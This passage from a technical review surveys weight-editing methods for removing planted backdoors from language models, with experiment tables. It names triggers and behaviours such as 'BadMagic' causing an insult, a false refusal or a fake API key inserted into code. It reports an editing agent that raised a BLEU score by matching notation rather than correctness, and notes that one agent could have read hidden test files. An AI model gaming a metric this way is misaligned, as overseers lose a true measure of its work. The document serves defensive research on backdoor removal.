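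### How well it removes backdoors

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with rank-8 LoRA. They planted three behaviours, each with two triggers: an insult ("You are stupid!"), a false refusal, and a fake API key inserted into code. One trigger was the word "BadMagic" and the other a line giving the current year. They compared NEEDLE with four defences that retrain the model:

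- Clean fine-tuning uses 100 ordinary examples.
- Overwrite fine-tuning inserts the trigger into the same 100 prompts and keeps their ordinary answers.
- CROW adds a penalty that keeps internal states similar from one layer to the next.
- BD-VAX compares clean and backdoored variants of the model to choose components to suppress, then fine-tunes.

The table gives averages over the six attacks, with Gemma first and Qwen second. Capability is the relative loss on general benchmarks, so a negative number is an improvement. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of 749 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

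| Method | Attack success rate | KL on ordinary prompts | Capability lost | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5%, 99.1% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7%, 5.0% | 0.03, 0.11 | 0.5%, 0.7% | +4.0, −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3%, 65.4% | 0.54, 0.57 | −0.8%, −2.0% | +1.4, −2.4 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.4%, 29.6% | 0.50, 0.55 | −0.7%, −1.9% | +6.0, +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0%, 63.3% | 0.64, 0.38 | 14.8%, 4.5% | +19.8, +3.6 |
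| BD-VAX | 37.6%, 27.8% | 0.73, 0.69 | −1.6%, −3.9% | +6.5, +1.4 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average attack success rate and the smallest KL divergence in both models. Overwrite fine-tuning is the fairest comparison because it is the only other method that is given the trigger, but its results differed sharply by behaviour. On the insult and the false refusal, it left an attack success rate of 1% or less in all eight cases and beat NEEDLE in seven of them. On the API key, it left a rate between 84% and 91.5%, while NEEDLE left 0%.

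Only requests for code elicit the key. NEEDLE estimated its direction for this attack from coding prompts, but overwrite fine-tuning used the same general-purpose prompts for every attack. The retraining may have failed because it contained too few coding requests, so the result doesn't show that projection removes this kind of backdoor better than retraining does.

Overwrite fine-tuning reduced safety more than NEEDLE did. In the false-refusal tests, it raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 4.4% to 23.4% with one trigger and from 1.2% to 18.7% with the other, while NEEDLE raised the same rates to 6.9% and 2.9%. However, NEEDLE left more of the false refusal in Qwen, with attack success rates of 11.5% and 15.5%, its worst results.

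NEEDLE's average safety gain on Qwen is also misleading because it comes from a single model, the one that insults the user when the prompt gives the year. The edit cut that model's rate of harmful answers from 57.0% to 28.5%. Over the other five attacks, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also tested NEEDLE against the "BadMagic" insult in a larger model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, and in fully fine-tuned versions of the two small models. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.5% in Gemma-3-12B-IT, and to 5.0% and 2.0% in the small models. Removing one direction per layer was enough to stop most of the insults, even after full fine-tuning.

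The KL divergence was 0.01 in all three models, compared with 0.05 for Gemma and 0.22 for Qwen in the main experiment on the same insult and trigger. The three models had been trained on 1,500 extra examples of ordinary answers and proper refusals. Their training also differed in other ways, but a cleaner link between the trigger and the behaviour may make the behaviour easier to remove without damaging the model.

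### The overlap with refusal

Removing b without protecting anything made the models more harmful. In Gemma with the "BadMagic" insult, it cut the attack success rate to 5.5% but raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 points. In Qwen, it raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.8 points. The full method limited these increases to 5.8 points in Gemma and 4.0 points in Qwen.

This appears to happen because the backdoor direction, b, overlaps with the directions behind refusal. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap as the cosine similarity between b and the refusal directions, averaged over the edited layers.

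| Behaviour | Model | With the main refusal direction | With all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Gemma | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Insult | Qwen | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| API key | Gemma | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| API key | Qwen | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| False refusal | Gemma | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| False refusal | Qwen | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Adding directions can't lower the similarity, but chance would contribute little to it, because a random direction in 2,500 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.04 with any four-dimensional subspace. The overlap is unsurprising for the false refusal, since the planted behaviour is itself a refusal. For the insult, most of the overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, so protecting only that direction helps little. In Gemma, doing so reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 points to 11.6, while protecting all four directions reduced it to about 7.

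The additional directions affect refusal. The researchers removed directions from the stream at one middle layer while the model responded to 128 harmful prompts that it had previously refused. Removing the main direction lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 95% to 48%, and removing the other three lowered it to 27%. Removing the same amounts along random directions left refusal rates between 64% and 92%. The effects were smaller in Qwen but ranked in the same order.

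The regression step contributed much less than the choice of directions. Without the regression step, harmful answers in Gemma rose by 6.7 percentage points instead of 5.8, a difference of about seven answers in 749. An editor could reasonably start with the simple formula and add the regression step only if tests show it is needed.

All the comparisons with plain removal used the "BadMagic" insult, so the claim that removal weakens safety is based on one behaviour in two models. Those models were also unusually unsafe before any edit. Their training data contained no refusals, and they gave harmful answers to 48% (Gemma) and 37% (Qwen) of the harmful prompts. The same edit might weaken safety less, or more, in a model that refuses more reliably.

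The choice of layers also affects the result. Editing all 34 layers of Gemma eliminated the insult and raised harmful answers by only 2.1 points, but capability loss grew from 0.2% to 4.1% and KL divergence rose from 0.05 to 0.22.

### Does NEEDLE repair the model?

Kim and colleagues aim for repair, but their edit is a form of suppression because the condition bᵀW* = 0 also applies when the user has asked for the behaviour.

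The tests don't show which of the two the method achieves. They measure KL divergence on triggered prompts only against the backdoored model's triggered answers, which still contain the insult or the key, so the divergence should be large after a successful edit. Comparing the edited model's triggered answers with the backdoored model's untriggered ones would have tested the stated goal directly.

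The four-cell test has two cells in which the prompt properly calls for the behaviour, but only one has any evidence. Refusal is the proper response to a harmful request, and Gemma and Qwen still refuse most of the 749 harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues report no test of harmful prompts that also contain the trigger. They also never asked an edited model to write an insult, for example in dialogue for a rude character, or to write code that stores an API key.

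Projecting out a backdoor direction might make ordinary requests fail if they need the words linked to that direction. The researchers decoded the backdoor directions into words with the same kind of lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used on write directions. The insult direction decoded to "stupid" and "idiots" in Gemma, and in Qwen also to "bad" and "terrible", which a film review might need. The API key direction decoded to "KEY", "TOKEN" and "SECRET" in Qwen, which are common in code for logging in to a service.

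The edited models scored about as well as before on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but these mostly ask for short, self-contained functions that rarely need credentials. Credential-related words can still reach the output through other directions and the unedited early layers, so the edit may have weakened the models' ability to write credentials without removing it. Twenty requests for a configuration file with a placeholder key would be an initial test of this ability.

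### Choosing when an edit acts

In NEEDLE, the read direction is fixed, because an edit that must remove everything along b has to respond to every input that produces a component along b. In Steer2Edit, Sun and colleagues choose the read direction k of each edit λ(k·h)u separately, but they get the same direction as plain projection, which is Wᵀu scaled to unit length.

With this k, the edit works as a volume control. If a is the length of Wᵀu, the output along u becomes

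(1 + λ/a) × (the output along u before the edit)

Setting λ = −a removes the direction completely (plain projection), and smaller negative values weaken it. In the earlier gardening example, the fine-tuned matrix had the row (1.4, 4.8, 5) along the rhyming direction, and the model rhymed when the response exceeded 4. Halving that row lowers the response to the marker from 6.2 to 3.1 and the response to a request for verse from 6.4 to 3.2. The model stops rhyming in both cases because the edit doesn't distinguish between the reasons for rhyming.

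What Steer2Edit does choose is how strongly to edit each component. It scores each attention head and MLP neuron by the cosine similarity g between the behaviour's direction and the component's output for its average input, and sets

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Components with a score below ρα stay unchanged, which protects most of the model. An MLP neuron passes on a single number, so the only choice of read direction is its sign. An edit to one neuron acts only when that neuron is active, so the choice of neurons also determines which inputs the edit affects.

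Sun and colleagues used the method to strengthen refusal, make answers more truthful and shorten reasoning. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the refusal rate under two jailbreak attacks rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, while average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Changing the read direction while keeping the write direction fixed had a large effect on accuracy on the unrelated benchmarks. With the component's average input as the read direction, the refusal rate was almost the same, at 87.9%, but accuracy fell further, to 21.8%. With the top read direction of the component's own weight matrix, accuracy stayed at 34.4%, but the refusal rate reached only 66.4%.

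The experiments also measured needless refusals. The original model refused 60.1% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, and the edited model refused about 66%. With a standard steering method, which adds a vector to the model's internal states, the model refused these prompts at the same rate as the edited model but refused only 60.5% of the jailbreak prompts. This supports the claim that Steer2Edit acts selectively. But none of the behaviours tested depended on a trigger, so the experiments can't show whether a rank-one edit could separate a trigger from a legitimate request.

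Combining the two methods suggests an edit that might do so. A defender who knows the trigger can estimate not only b but also t, the direction that the trigger adds to a matrix's input, and subtract only the response that connects them:

W′ = W − b(bᵀWt)tᵀ

In the gardening example, this edit changes the row from (1.4, 4.8, 5) to (1.4, 0, 5). It also deletes any response to t that the original matrix had along b, but in this example there was none. The model ignores the marker, keeps its playful tone and still writes verse on request, as it does when an editor with the original weights removes t from the read side of the delta.

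Neither Kim and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested this edit, and it could fail in the later layers. If the model has already turned "marlinspike" into a general signal to rhyme by those layers, t will match the signal from a request for verse, and the edit will suppress rhyming in both cases.

### Adding and subtracting whole deltas

Contrastive weight steering takes its direction from the weights instead of the activations. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait, such as agreeing with the user too readily, and another copy to show the opposite. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives a direction in weight space:

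w = θ₊ − θ₋

Both copies learn from similar prompts, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share and leaves mainly the trait. Adding a multiple of w to another model of the same family strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Because the trait is unconditional, a model with less of it agrees less readily on every prompt, so the result resembles suppression even when the change is desirable. A defender could make the contrast conditional by training both copies on triggered prompts, one with rhyming answers and one with plain answers. The difference between their weights should then contain more of the link between the trigger and the rhymes. But the plain copy would still learn not to rhyme in general, unless its training data also included requests for verse, with and without the trigger, answered in verse.

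### An early experiment with low-rank replacements

Researchers were already editing backdoored language models with low-rank matrices before these methods existed. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, replaced whole MLPs with matrices of rank one or two. They recorded an MLP's outputs, took the main directions a₁, a₂, … along which these varied, and substituted

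f(h) = Σ σᵢ(aᵢ·h)aᵢ

Each term reads and writes along the same direction, and the strengths σᵢ are the only numbers to tune.

Lamparth and Reuel first did this in toy models with 338,000 parameters, trained on lists of positive and negative words. Normally a positive word follows a positive word and a negative word follows a negative one, but after a trigger word the model switches from positive to negative. They measured the share of negative words among the ten most probable next words. In one model, they replaced the first MLP with a rank-one matrix and reduced its strength to 60%. The share after the trigger fell from 0.35 to 0, while after two negative words it stayed at 1.

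The toy model was still negative where the context called for it. The NEEDLE experiments lack this kind of check for the insult and the key. The repair is incomplete, however. The loss on test data rose from 5.46 to 5.96 because a rank-one matrix can't do everything the MLP did. The published tests also don't include a trigger in a negative context.

In a second toy model, a badly tuned edit with one strength reversed removed the ordinary behaviour and preserved the backdoor. The share of negative words fell from 1 to 0.08 after two negative words, but rose from 0.23 to 0.41 after the trigger.

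The results in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) were weaker. Lamparth and Reuel poisoned 3% of the training samples so that a three-word phrase triggered toxic text. They measured attack success as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the output. This was only 0.29 before any edit. Replacing the second and third MLPs with their average outputs lowered it to 0.12, and rank-two replacements lowered it to 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the strengths used. They didn't report whether GPT-2 could still continue a toxic passage.

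The early MLPs carried much of this backdoor, but freezing a single later MLP during the poisoned training reduced the attack success rate about as much as freezing an early one. The rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.14 whether the frozen MLP was in the 2nd, 13th, 16th or 22nd layer.

### When suppression is good enough

Some planted behaviours are never appropriate. Nobody needs a model that inserts one particular fake key into their code, and a company may be happy for its support assistant never to call a customer stupid. Removing the ability to produce such behaviours does no harm, so an editor can avoid the difficult job of separating the trigger from legitimate requests.

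Suppression may even be safer in these cases. A read-side edit blocks only the trigger that the editor knows, so the model will still respond to any other trigger the attacker planted. Removing the write direction should also stop the behaviour for an unknown trigger if that trigger acts through the same direction. Kim and colleagues didn't test this. They also estimated every direction on the model that they then edited, so their results don't show whether a direction estimated on one fine-tune would work on another.

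Removing a direction can also affect wanted behaviours that depend on it. The fake API key is never wanted, but words like "TOKEN" and "SECRET" are, and the direction behind the insult also supported some refusals. Suppressing a direction therefore requires evidence that it has no other important use. That evidence is fairly good for the API key, since its direction overlaps little with refusal, coding scores hardly changed and the KL divergence was at most 0.03. The edit has not yet been tested on code that handles credentials.

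A measured rate of zero also does not rule out rare failures, which matters when even one would be harmful. With NEEDLE, none of the four models produced the key on any of its 200 triggered prompts, but a model with a true rate of 1.5% would have the same result about one time in twenty. A developer who uses one of these models to write thousands of files should also scan the code for the key, which is simple because the string is fixed.

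Suppressing refusal in general isn't an acceptable way to remove a false refusal, because the model must still refuse harmful requests. Protecting the refusal directions helps only partly, because the more the planted refusal resembles a real one, the less the edit can change. In Qwen, where the two overlapped most, between a ninth and a sixth of triggered prompts still received the false refusal.

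## Experiments in which an AI agent chooses the edit

NEEDLE applies one formula to every backdoor, and the defender supplies only the trigger and some prompts. In November 2026, several groups reported a less fixed approach, in which a strong language model studies another network's weights, runs experiments and decides what to change. This is called weight-space programming, which *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) defines as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, from a description in ordinary language, without an optimiser or gradient descent.

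None of these groups appears to have repaired a trigger-conditioned behaviour in a language model this way. Their experiments are still relevant to repair because they test whether an agent can find a good small edit and how much of the result is due to the agent.

### A model that got stuck in loops

Takehi and colleagues at MIT started this work with a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November 2026. They used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights. Qwen tended to repeat the same reasoning until it reached its length limit. Astra worked in a Python environment, where it read Qwen's answers to practice mathematics problems and looked for the cause of the repetition. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours.

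*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same framework. The agent, Astra, gets 50 requests to the target model. Each request either generates answers to questions, with scores if the correct answers are known, or runs the model on a fixed text and returns its token probabilities and internal activations. Between requests, Astra can run up to 300 Python analyses to inspect weights and compute edits, but these can't run the target model. At the end, Astra picks one version of the model, which may be the original, and the researchers score it on questions Astra has never seen.

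In the MIT experiment, Astra settled on 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of layers 15 and 19. Each column is what one hidden unit adds to the residual stream, so the edit changed the contributions of 128 units, using 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest figures. The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, from 13.8% to 67.1% on easier word problems, and from 21% to 62.3% on a test of following instructions.

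Most of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. The unedited Qwen model finished only about 7% of its answers and scored 7.9%, so its score could hardly rise until it finished more of them. When Takehi and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom loops, they got no significant improvement in mathematics. Gemma's ordinary slips in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one local fault that an edit could remove. Editing helped Qwen finish its answers but added no mathematical ability to either model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) also cites a critic's finding that the Qwen gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

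The looping fault appeared on most of the mathematics prompts and was not conditioned on a trigger, so there was no untriggered answer for a repaired answer to match. Looping, like the fake API key, is never wanted, so suppressing it everywhere does no harm. An agent that had to stop the gardening model from rhyming after "marlinspike" would have to leave rhyming available for people who ask for verse. The Qwen experiment did not test this selectivity.

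Repeating the search gives very different edits. Hu and colleagues ran it three times on the same model and test, and the gains were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. All three edits modified the MLP writer of layer 23, which the MIT edit had not changed. The best edit changed 1,023 values in a single column, while the worst changed more than a million through a rank-one update. Evidently, edits at several depths can interrupt the loops, which fits the earlier evidence from fact editing that a fault's location doesn't determine the best place to edit.

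The best mathematics edit also raised the model's score on SciBench, a set of science problems, by 20.10 points. A separate search run directly on SciBench raised it by only 17.11. Both searches probably removed the same obstacle.

### Development scores and held-out scores

An agent that scores its edits dozens of times on the same questions may overfit to them. Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches in total across Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and they report scores on both development and held-out questions. On a scientific coding test, the smaller model's best development score rose from 11.11% to 50.00%, but it solved none of the held-out problems before or after the edit. The development questions checked single steps, while the held-out problems required a complete working program. On medical questions, the same model gained 17.19 points in development and 0.24 on the held-out set.

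Astra often noticed the problem itself, and it kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches. One rejected candidate, for the 9B model, gained 29.69 points on the mathematics development problems but would have lost 0.35 points on the held-out test, where the original weights already scored 97.70%. It is worth giving any agent that edits weights the option to leave them unchanged and a reason to choose that option.

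### What the agent adds to the numerical operation

An agent's edit may work because the agent chose well, or because the matrix operation it used would have worked whoever applied it. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) tests these explanations by having an agent and several scripts use the same operation to try to repair five small language models. The researchers had damaged the models in a known way, so they had the original weights for comparison.

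The damage resembles a singular component of a weight delta. In each of two layers, the researchers added a rank-one term to 64 columns of the MLP writer. Its write direction pushed the model towards hesitation words and away from the right answers. They chose columns whose hidden units were highly active on an ordinary calibration text, so the fault acted on prompts in general and had no trigger. The repair operation was

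W′ = W − αUUᵀWM

where the columns of U are the directions to remove, M is a mask that selects some of the hidden units, and α is the strength. This is the whole-matrix projection again, limited to certain columns. It doesn't undo the damage exactly. If an original column is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0), subtracting the damage restores (1, 2), but projecting out the horizontal direction leaves (0, 2). Bolla and colleagues therefore measured the remaining error in the weights as well as the behaviour.

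The agent chose which layers to edit, how to estimate the direction, how many columns to use and how strong to make the edit. It could score up to five candidates on 32 development questions, which gave four examples and a distracting clause, then asked for an adjective such as "hot" or "cold". The final test had 64 questions about new things. The table gives the average accuracy on that test over three random versions of the damage, for the three models that generate text.

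| | SmolLM2-135M | Pythia-70M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| Damaged model | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed rule, direction from activations | 74.5% | 66.1% | 54.2% |
| Fixed rule, direction from weights | 74.5% | 0% | 76.6% |
| Script that tries five candidates | 74.5% | 66.1% | 75.5% |
| Black-box search with five trials | 74.5% | 0% | 76.6% |
| Agent's first candidate | 74.5% | 66.1% | 54.2% |
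| Agent's final choice | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.6% |

On every model, the agent's first candidates scored the same as the fixed rule that takes its direction from activations. Feedback then helped on Qwen2.5, where that rule had largely failed on one of the three versions of the damage and the agent switched to a direction taken from the weights. On Pythia, feedback lowered the score by one question in 192. Neither of the two fixed rules in the table worked on all three models. A script that tried five preset candidates and kept the best worked on all three, as did another fixed rule, which removed the direction estimated from activations from every column of the chosen layers and scored 74.0%, 62.0% and 75.5%. Neither the script nor this rule needed a language model to choose the edit.

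The agent beat the black-box search on Pythia by a wide margin. The search, a standard optimiser that proposes settings, scores them and updates its guesses, had five trials, which weren't enough on that model. In a harder test, with damage to both attention and MLP weights, scripted and agent-led selection each raised the mean accuracy of the five models from 24.89% to 71.25%.

The agent's final edits left about 7% of the damage in the weights of the three models in the table. On a second test, which changed the sentence structure and the distracting clauses, the repaired Pythia scored 14.6%, against 14.1% for the original. This low score is the right result because the aim was to restore the original model. Ordinary LoRA training on 32 examples brought Qwen2.5 to 89.6% on the first test, well above the original's 76.6%, so it taught the model something new. Pythia still scored zero after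 ordinary LoRA training.

The first test alone would not have revealed the damage to BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Its accuracy on that test was 65.6% before the damage and 65.1% after. On the reworded questions, its accuracy fell from 53.1% to 13.0%, and the agent's edit raised it to 50.0%.

The agent may have had access to information that the test was meant to hide. Its ordinary tools didn't return the original weights or the test answers, but everything ran on one host, and only an instruction barred the agent from reading the source files. The agent could also see the name of the damage type, which sometimes revealed the damage's rank or extent. The records don't identify the exact version of the language model that did the editing, so nobody can repeat the sessions exactly.

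### Scripts that need no agent

Yao (2026) replaces the agent with a script in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* The script measures the weights and activations, locates the anomaly, applies one of four kinds of edit and checks the result. It uses only forward passes. The four kinds of edit are clipping extreme weights, projecting out a direction, rescaling features whose statistics have shifted, and refitting the last layer by ridge regression. If the edit helps too little or does too much harm elsewhere, the script restores the old weights.

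Yao used the projection to remove a backdoor from DINOv2-Base, an image classifier with 86.6 million weights. With 64 unlabelled pairs of images, the projection cut the rate at which a visual trigger produced the attacker's label from 100% to 0%, and accuracy on clean images went from 98.39% to 98.44%. Fine-Pruning, an established defence that removes units and retrains, left the attack success rate at 100%. The language models in the study had other faults, such as corrupted weights and overlong reasoning, so the backdoor result is about image classification only. The result also doesn't show whether the edited model labelled triggered images correctly.

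The projection has a refinement that matters for repair. Yao's version moves the output along a direction towards its average on clean inputs, not towards zero:

W′ = (I − αUUᵀ)W

b′ = (I − αUUᵀ)b + αUUᵀμ₊

Here b is the constant that the layer adds to its output, and μ₊ is the mean output on clean examples. In the gardening model, plain questions give 1.4 along the rhyming direction, so at α = 1 the edited layer would give 1.4 on every input. The marker would then have no effect and the model would keep its playful tone, but it would no longer rhyme when asked for verse.

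Yao proves a bound that explains when this is harmless. If the fault lies entirely in the removed directions, the expected damage on clean inputs has an upper limit that depends on

tr(UᵀΣ₊U)

which is the variance of the clean activations along those directions. Where clean inputs don't vary along U, the limit is zero. A coloured patch that no ordinary photograph contains may well have such a direction to itself. Rhyming doesn't, because requests for verse are ordinary inputs that vary along it.

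The script can also choose which edit a damaged model needs. Yao compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, which used the same four tools and so could not make coding mistakes. In 18 trials on DINOv2-Base with six kinds of hidden fault, the script picked the right edit in 15 and Qwen in 6. The comparison favours the script because each of its rules targets a kind of fault that Yao had in mind, and because Qwen was far weaker than Astra. But all three of the script's failures were on the backdoor, where it made no useful edit and the score stayed at 42.5%. An exhaustive search over the same tools reached 65.0%.

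The rules would also miss a well-hidden backdoor for a more general reason. Unless somebody supplies paired examples, the script stops once the model reaches 95% of a reference score. A well-hidden backdoor doesn't affect ordinary performance, so a model that has one passes this check.

Scripts can do something about looping as well. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model from the MIT experiment, Yao's method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14.1% to 52.3% under a tight limit on answer length. One of its edits leaves the MLPs alone and changes the row of the output matrix that scores the token for ending the reasoning. The method takes the average internal state during repetitive passages, μ_tail, and removes the part that lies along states from normal reasoning, whose directions form the columns of Q:

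d ∝ (I − QQᵀ)μ_tail

Adding a multiple of d to the row makes the model more likely to stop reasoning when its state looks like a loop. The edit has little effect on other states, so it is closer to a repair than a projection that acts on every state.

The Hindustan Times reports that Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suspects agents like Astra do well at this because their training included earlier experiments by human researchers. That would fit the results of Bolla and colleagues, whose agent started with the standard recipe. An agent may still be useful when nobody knows what kind of fault to expect, since a script can only use the recipes its author gave it. When the defender already knows the trigger, there is less to choose, and NEEDLE did not need an agent.

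### Random edits and misleading scores

Takehi and colleagues didn't compare Astra's edit with a random edit of the same size. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalpel and Brush* that this leaves open how much of the effect came from the direction Astra found and how much from disturbing the model at all. This is a serious doubt for looping, because a model stuck in a loop might escape after almost any change to its state. It also applies to triggers, since removing a random word's direction weakened the backdoors in small models.

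Koltcov and colleagues had an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The agent had full access to the weights and the training data, but could score edits on the development set at most 50 times. The protocol also included random edits of the same size and shape as the agent's, and a correctness check that the agent never saw. One task was solving differential equations, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the written answer overlaps with a reference answer.

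The agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights and raised the test score by 24% to 32% on second-order equations. On equations with a polynomial right-hand side, the score rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. The share of correct solutions didn't change. The model had already solved about nine in ten of these equations, but it wrote the solutions in a different notation from the reference answers, for instance without braces around subscripts. The agent identified this mismatch and edited the model to use the references' notation.

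Nobody had told the agent that notation didn't matter, so it did what raised its score. The study's correctness check revealed the problem because the agent couldn't optimise against it. The same problem could easily arise when repairing a backdoor. An agent with 50 attempts to lower a count of phrases such as "sorry" might produce a model that still refuses in other words.

The edits produced a real improvement on a second task, in which the model had to label short comments with one of seven emotions. They raised its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the labels, from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. Koltcov and colleagues then wrote a ridge-regression classifier into the rows of weights that the agent had picked, and got 0.424. So once the agent had found where to edit and in what form, a standard calculation chose the values about as well as the agent did. They leave open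 whether a script would have found where to edit.

*WeightBench* (2026) limits computation and the size of edits to try to keep trial and error from affecting the results. Under these limits, the language models it tested could write small control networks from scratch, but they were not precise enough to patch faults without causing severe damage elsewhere.

### Recognising a poisoned model without finding its trigger

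An agent that could read the trigger from the weights could save a defender a lot of work. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested this in a three-day sprint by giving Astra weights as plain text, with no way to run code. It identified a small language model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10. It also identified a malicious adapter (a separately stored set of fine-tuning weights) in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

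An agent of this kind can flag a problem, but unlike the scan that recovered trigger words from small models, it can't find the trigger that a read-side edit or NEEDLE requires.

Other tests suggest why. Astra named the game that a small network played in every run, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so it was using information in the weights. But on networks trained to play three games the researchers had invented, it mostly recovered the layout of the board and missed the rules, such as which action did what. A person can see the layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* similarly concludes that one model, reading weights unaided, relied on local arithmetic and prior expectations. A trigger links an input to a behaviour many layers later, which is the kind of relationship these readings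 missed.

Letting the agent run the target model generally helps. In the MIT experiments, the agent couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user), but it could after inspecting their attention patterns. With a hidden trigger, the runs look normal unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger. In the looping repair, Astra could see the failure on nearly every practice question, but an agent with 50 requests to a backdoored model would probably see only good answers.

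### A repair target from particle physics

The experiment closest to a true repair is in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026). It studied OmniLearned, a transformer trained on jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. One of the model's uses is to distinguish jets produced by W bosons from the far more common jets of other origin. The researchers set a threshold that kept 80% of W jets, then added to each jet one photon with 0.1% of the jet's momentum. This should have made almost no difference, but the model kept only 54% of W jets.

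The photon acts much like a trigger, though nobody planted it. OmniLearned was trained on several datasets with different detection limits, and part of its training was to tell them apart. Photons this weak occurred in the JetClass-II dataset but not in JetClass. The model assigned a 99% probability that a clean JetClass jet came from JetClass, and adding one photon below the JetClass limit cut that to 1.5%. An earlier version, trained on JetClass alone, wasn't sensitive to weak neutral particles. In the smallest OmniLearned, with 3.3 million weights, one attention head gave the added photon 57% of its attention, and replacing that head's output with its output on the clean jet removed 58% of the shift in the score.

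Physicists already had a name for the right behaviour. A quantity is infrared safe if the effect of an added particle vanishes as the particle's energy goes to zero. For a model F and a jet j, that means

F(j + weak particle) ≈ F(j)

This has the same form as Kim and colleagues' first condition for a repaired language model, which is that its answer to a triggered prompt should match its answer without the trigger. The physics version is easier to test because F is a number.

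The researchers also wrote down what the repair must leave alone. Their fine-tuning baseline minimises

L = L_hold + λL_IC + μL_phys

The first term penalises changed predictions on unmodified jets, and the second penalises sensitivity to added weak particles. The third preserves the model's response to real physical changes, such as how widely the particles spread. In the gardening model, the third term would penalise an edit that stopped the model from answering requests for verse in verse, a case that tests of backdoor removal tend to leave out. The third term turned out to be needed. Retraining the whole body of the model and its classifier removed most of the flaw but more than halved the response to physical changes. Low-rank training of only the attention modules and a small network that feeds them passed the researchers' checks.

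They then tried two kinds of direct edit. One removed three features that a sparse autoencoder had found. Language-model agents devised the other, without gradients and with at most 50 queries to the model. The agents worked on versions of the model with 3 million, 60 million and 400 million weights. Both kinds of edit removed almost all of the flaw, left the rest of the model's response nearly unchanged and altered far fewer weights than fine-tuning did. The edits were built using only W jets and ordinary jets, but the improvement carried over to the other kinds of jet, to the part of the model that generates jets, and to a newly trained component that predicts a jet's mass.

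Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues varied how much information they gave the agents, and the agents did better when they had information about the behaviour to repair. An agent told that a weak neutral particle shifts the score would know which inputs to compare, but it would still have to work out what a good result is. If it had target outputs, here the scores of the same jets without the particle, it could measure each attempt against them.

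For a trigger in a language model, a defender who knows the marker could easily get the targets by running the fine-tuned model on the same prompts without the marker. If the trigger makes the model rhyme, the prompts would have to include requests for verse. Otherwise, an agent could match every target by making the model unable to rhyme.

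## Tests on fresh prompts, triggers and models

An edit can pass every test on the prompts used to build it and still fail on a new one. When a paper reports that a repair "generalises", it may mean anything from success on a new question about ferns to success on a different model. The table orders these possibilities roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest, using the gardening model as an example. An edit fails a test if the rhyming comes back or if the edit spoils answers that had nothing to do with the marker.

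| What is new in the test | How the behaviour can return | How ordinary answers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of the same kind | The model rhymes on new questions that contain "marlinspike" | Advice on new plain questions gets worse |
| Position or wording of the trigger | It rhymes after "marlinspikes", or when the marker comes last | It misreads questions about the sailor's tool |
| Tasks, languages or long conversations | It rhymes in a French email, or many turns after the marker | It can't write verse on request in these settings |
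| Training seed | The same procedure fails on a model trained from another random start | The procedure damages a different ability each time |
| Fine-tune or model family | A direction found in one model has no effect in another | Removing it there takes away something useful |
| Training after the edit | The rhyming returns when the company adds new lessons | The edited model learns the new lessons worse than an unedited one |

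New prompts, trigger wordings and tasks test one edited model, while a new seed or model family tests the procedure that produced the edit. The second kind of test is only roughly broader, since a procedure that works on ten model families could still fail on the plural trigger "marlinspikes" in all of them.

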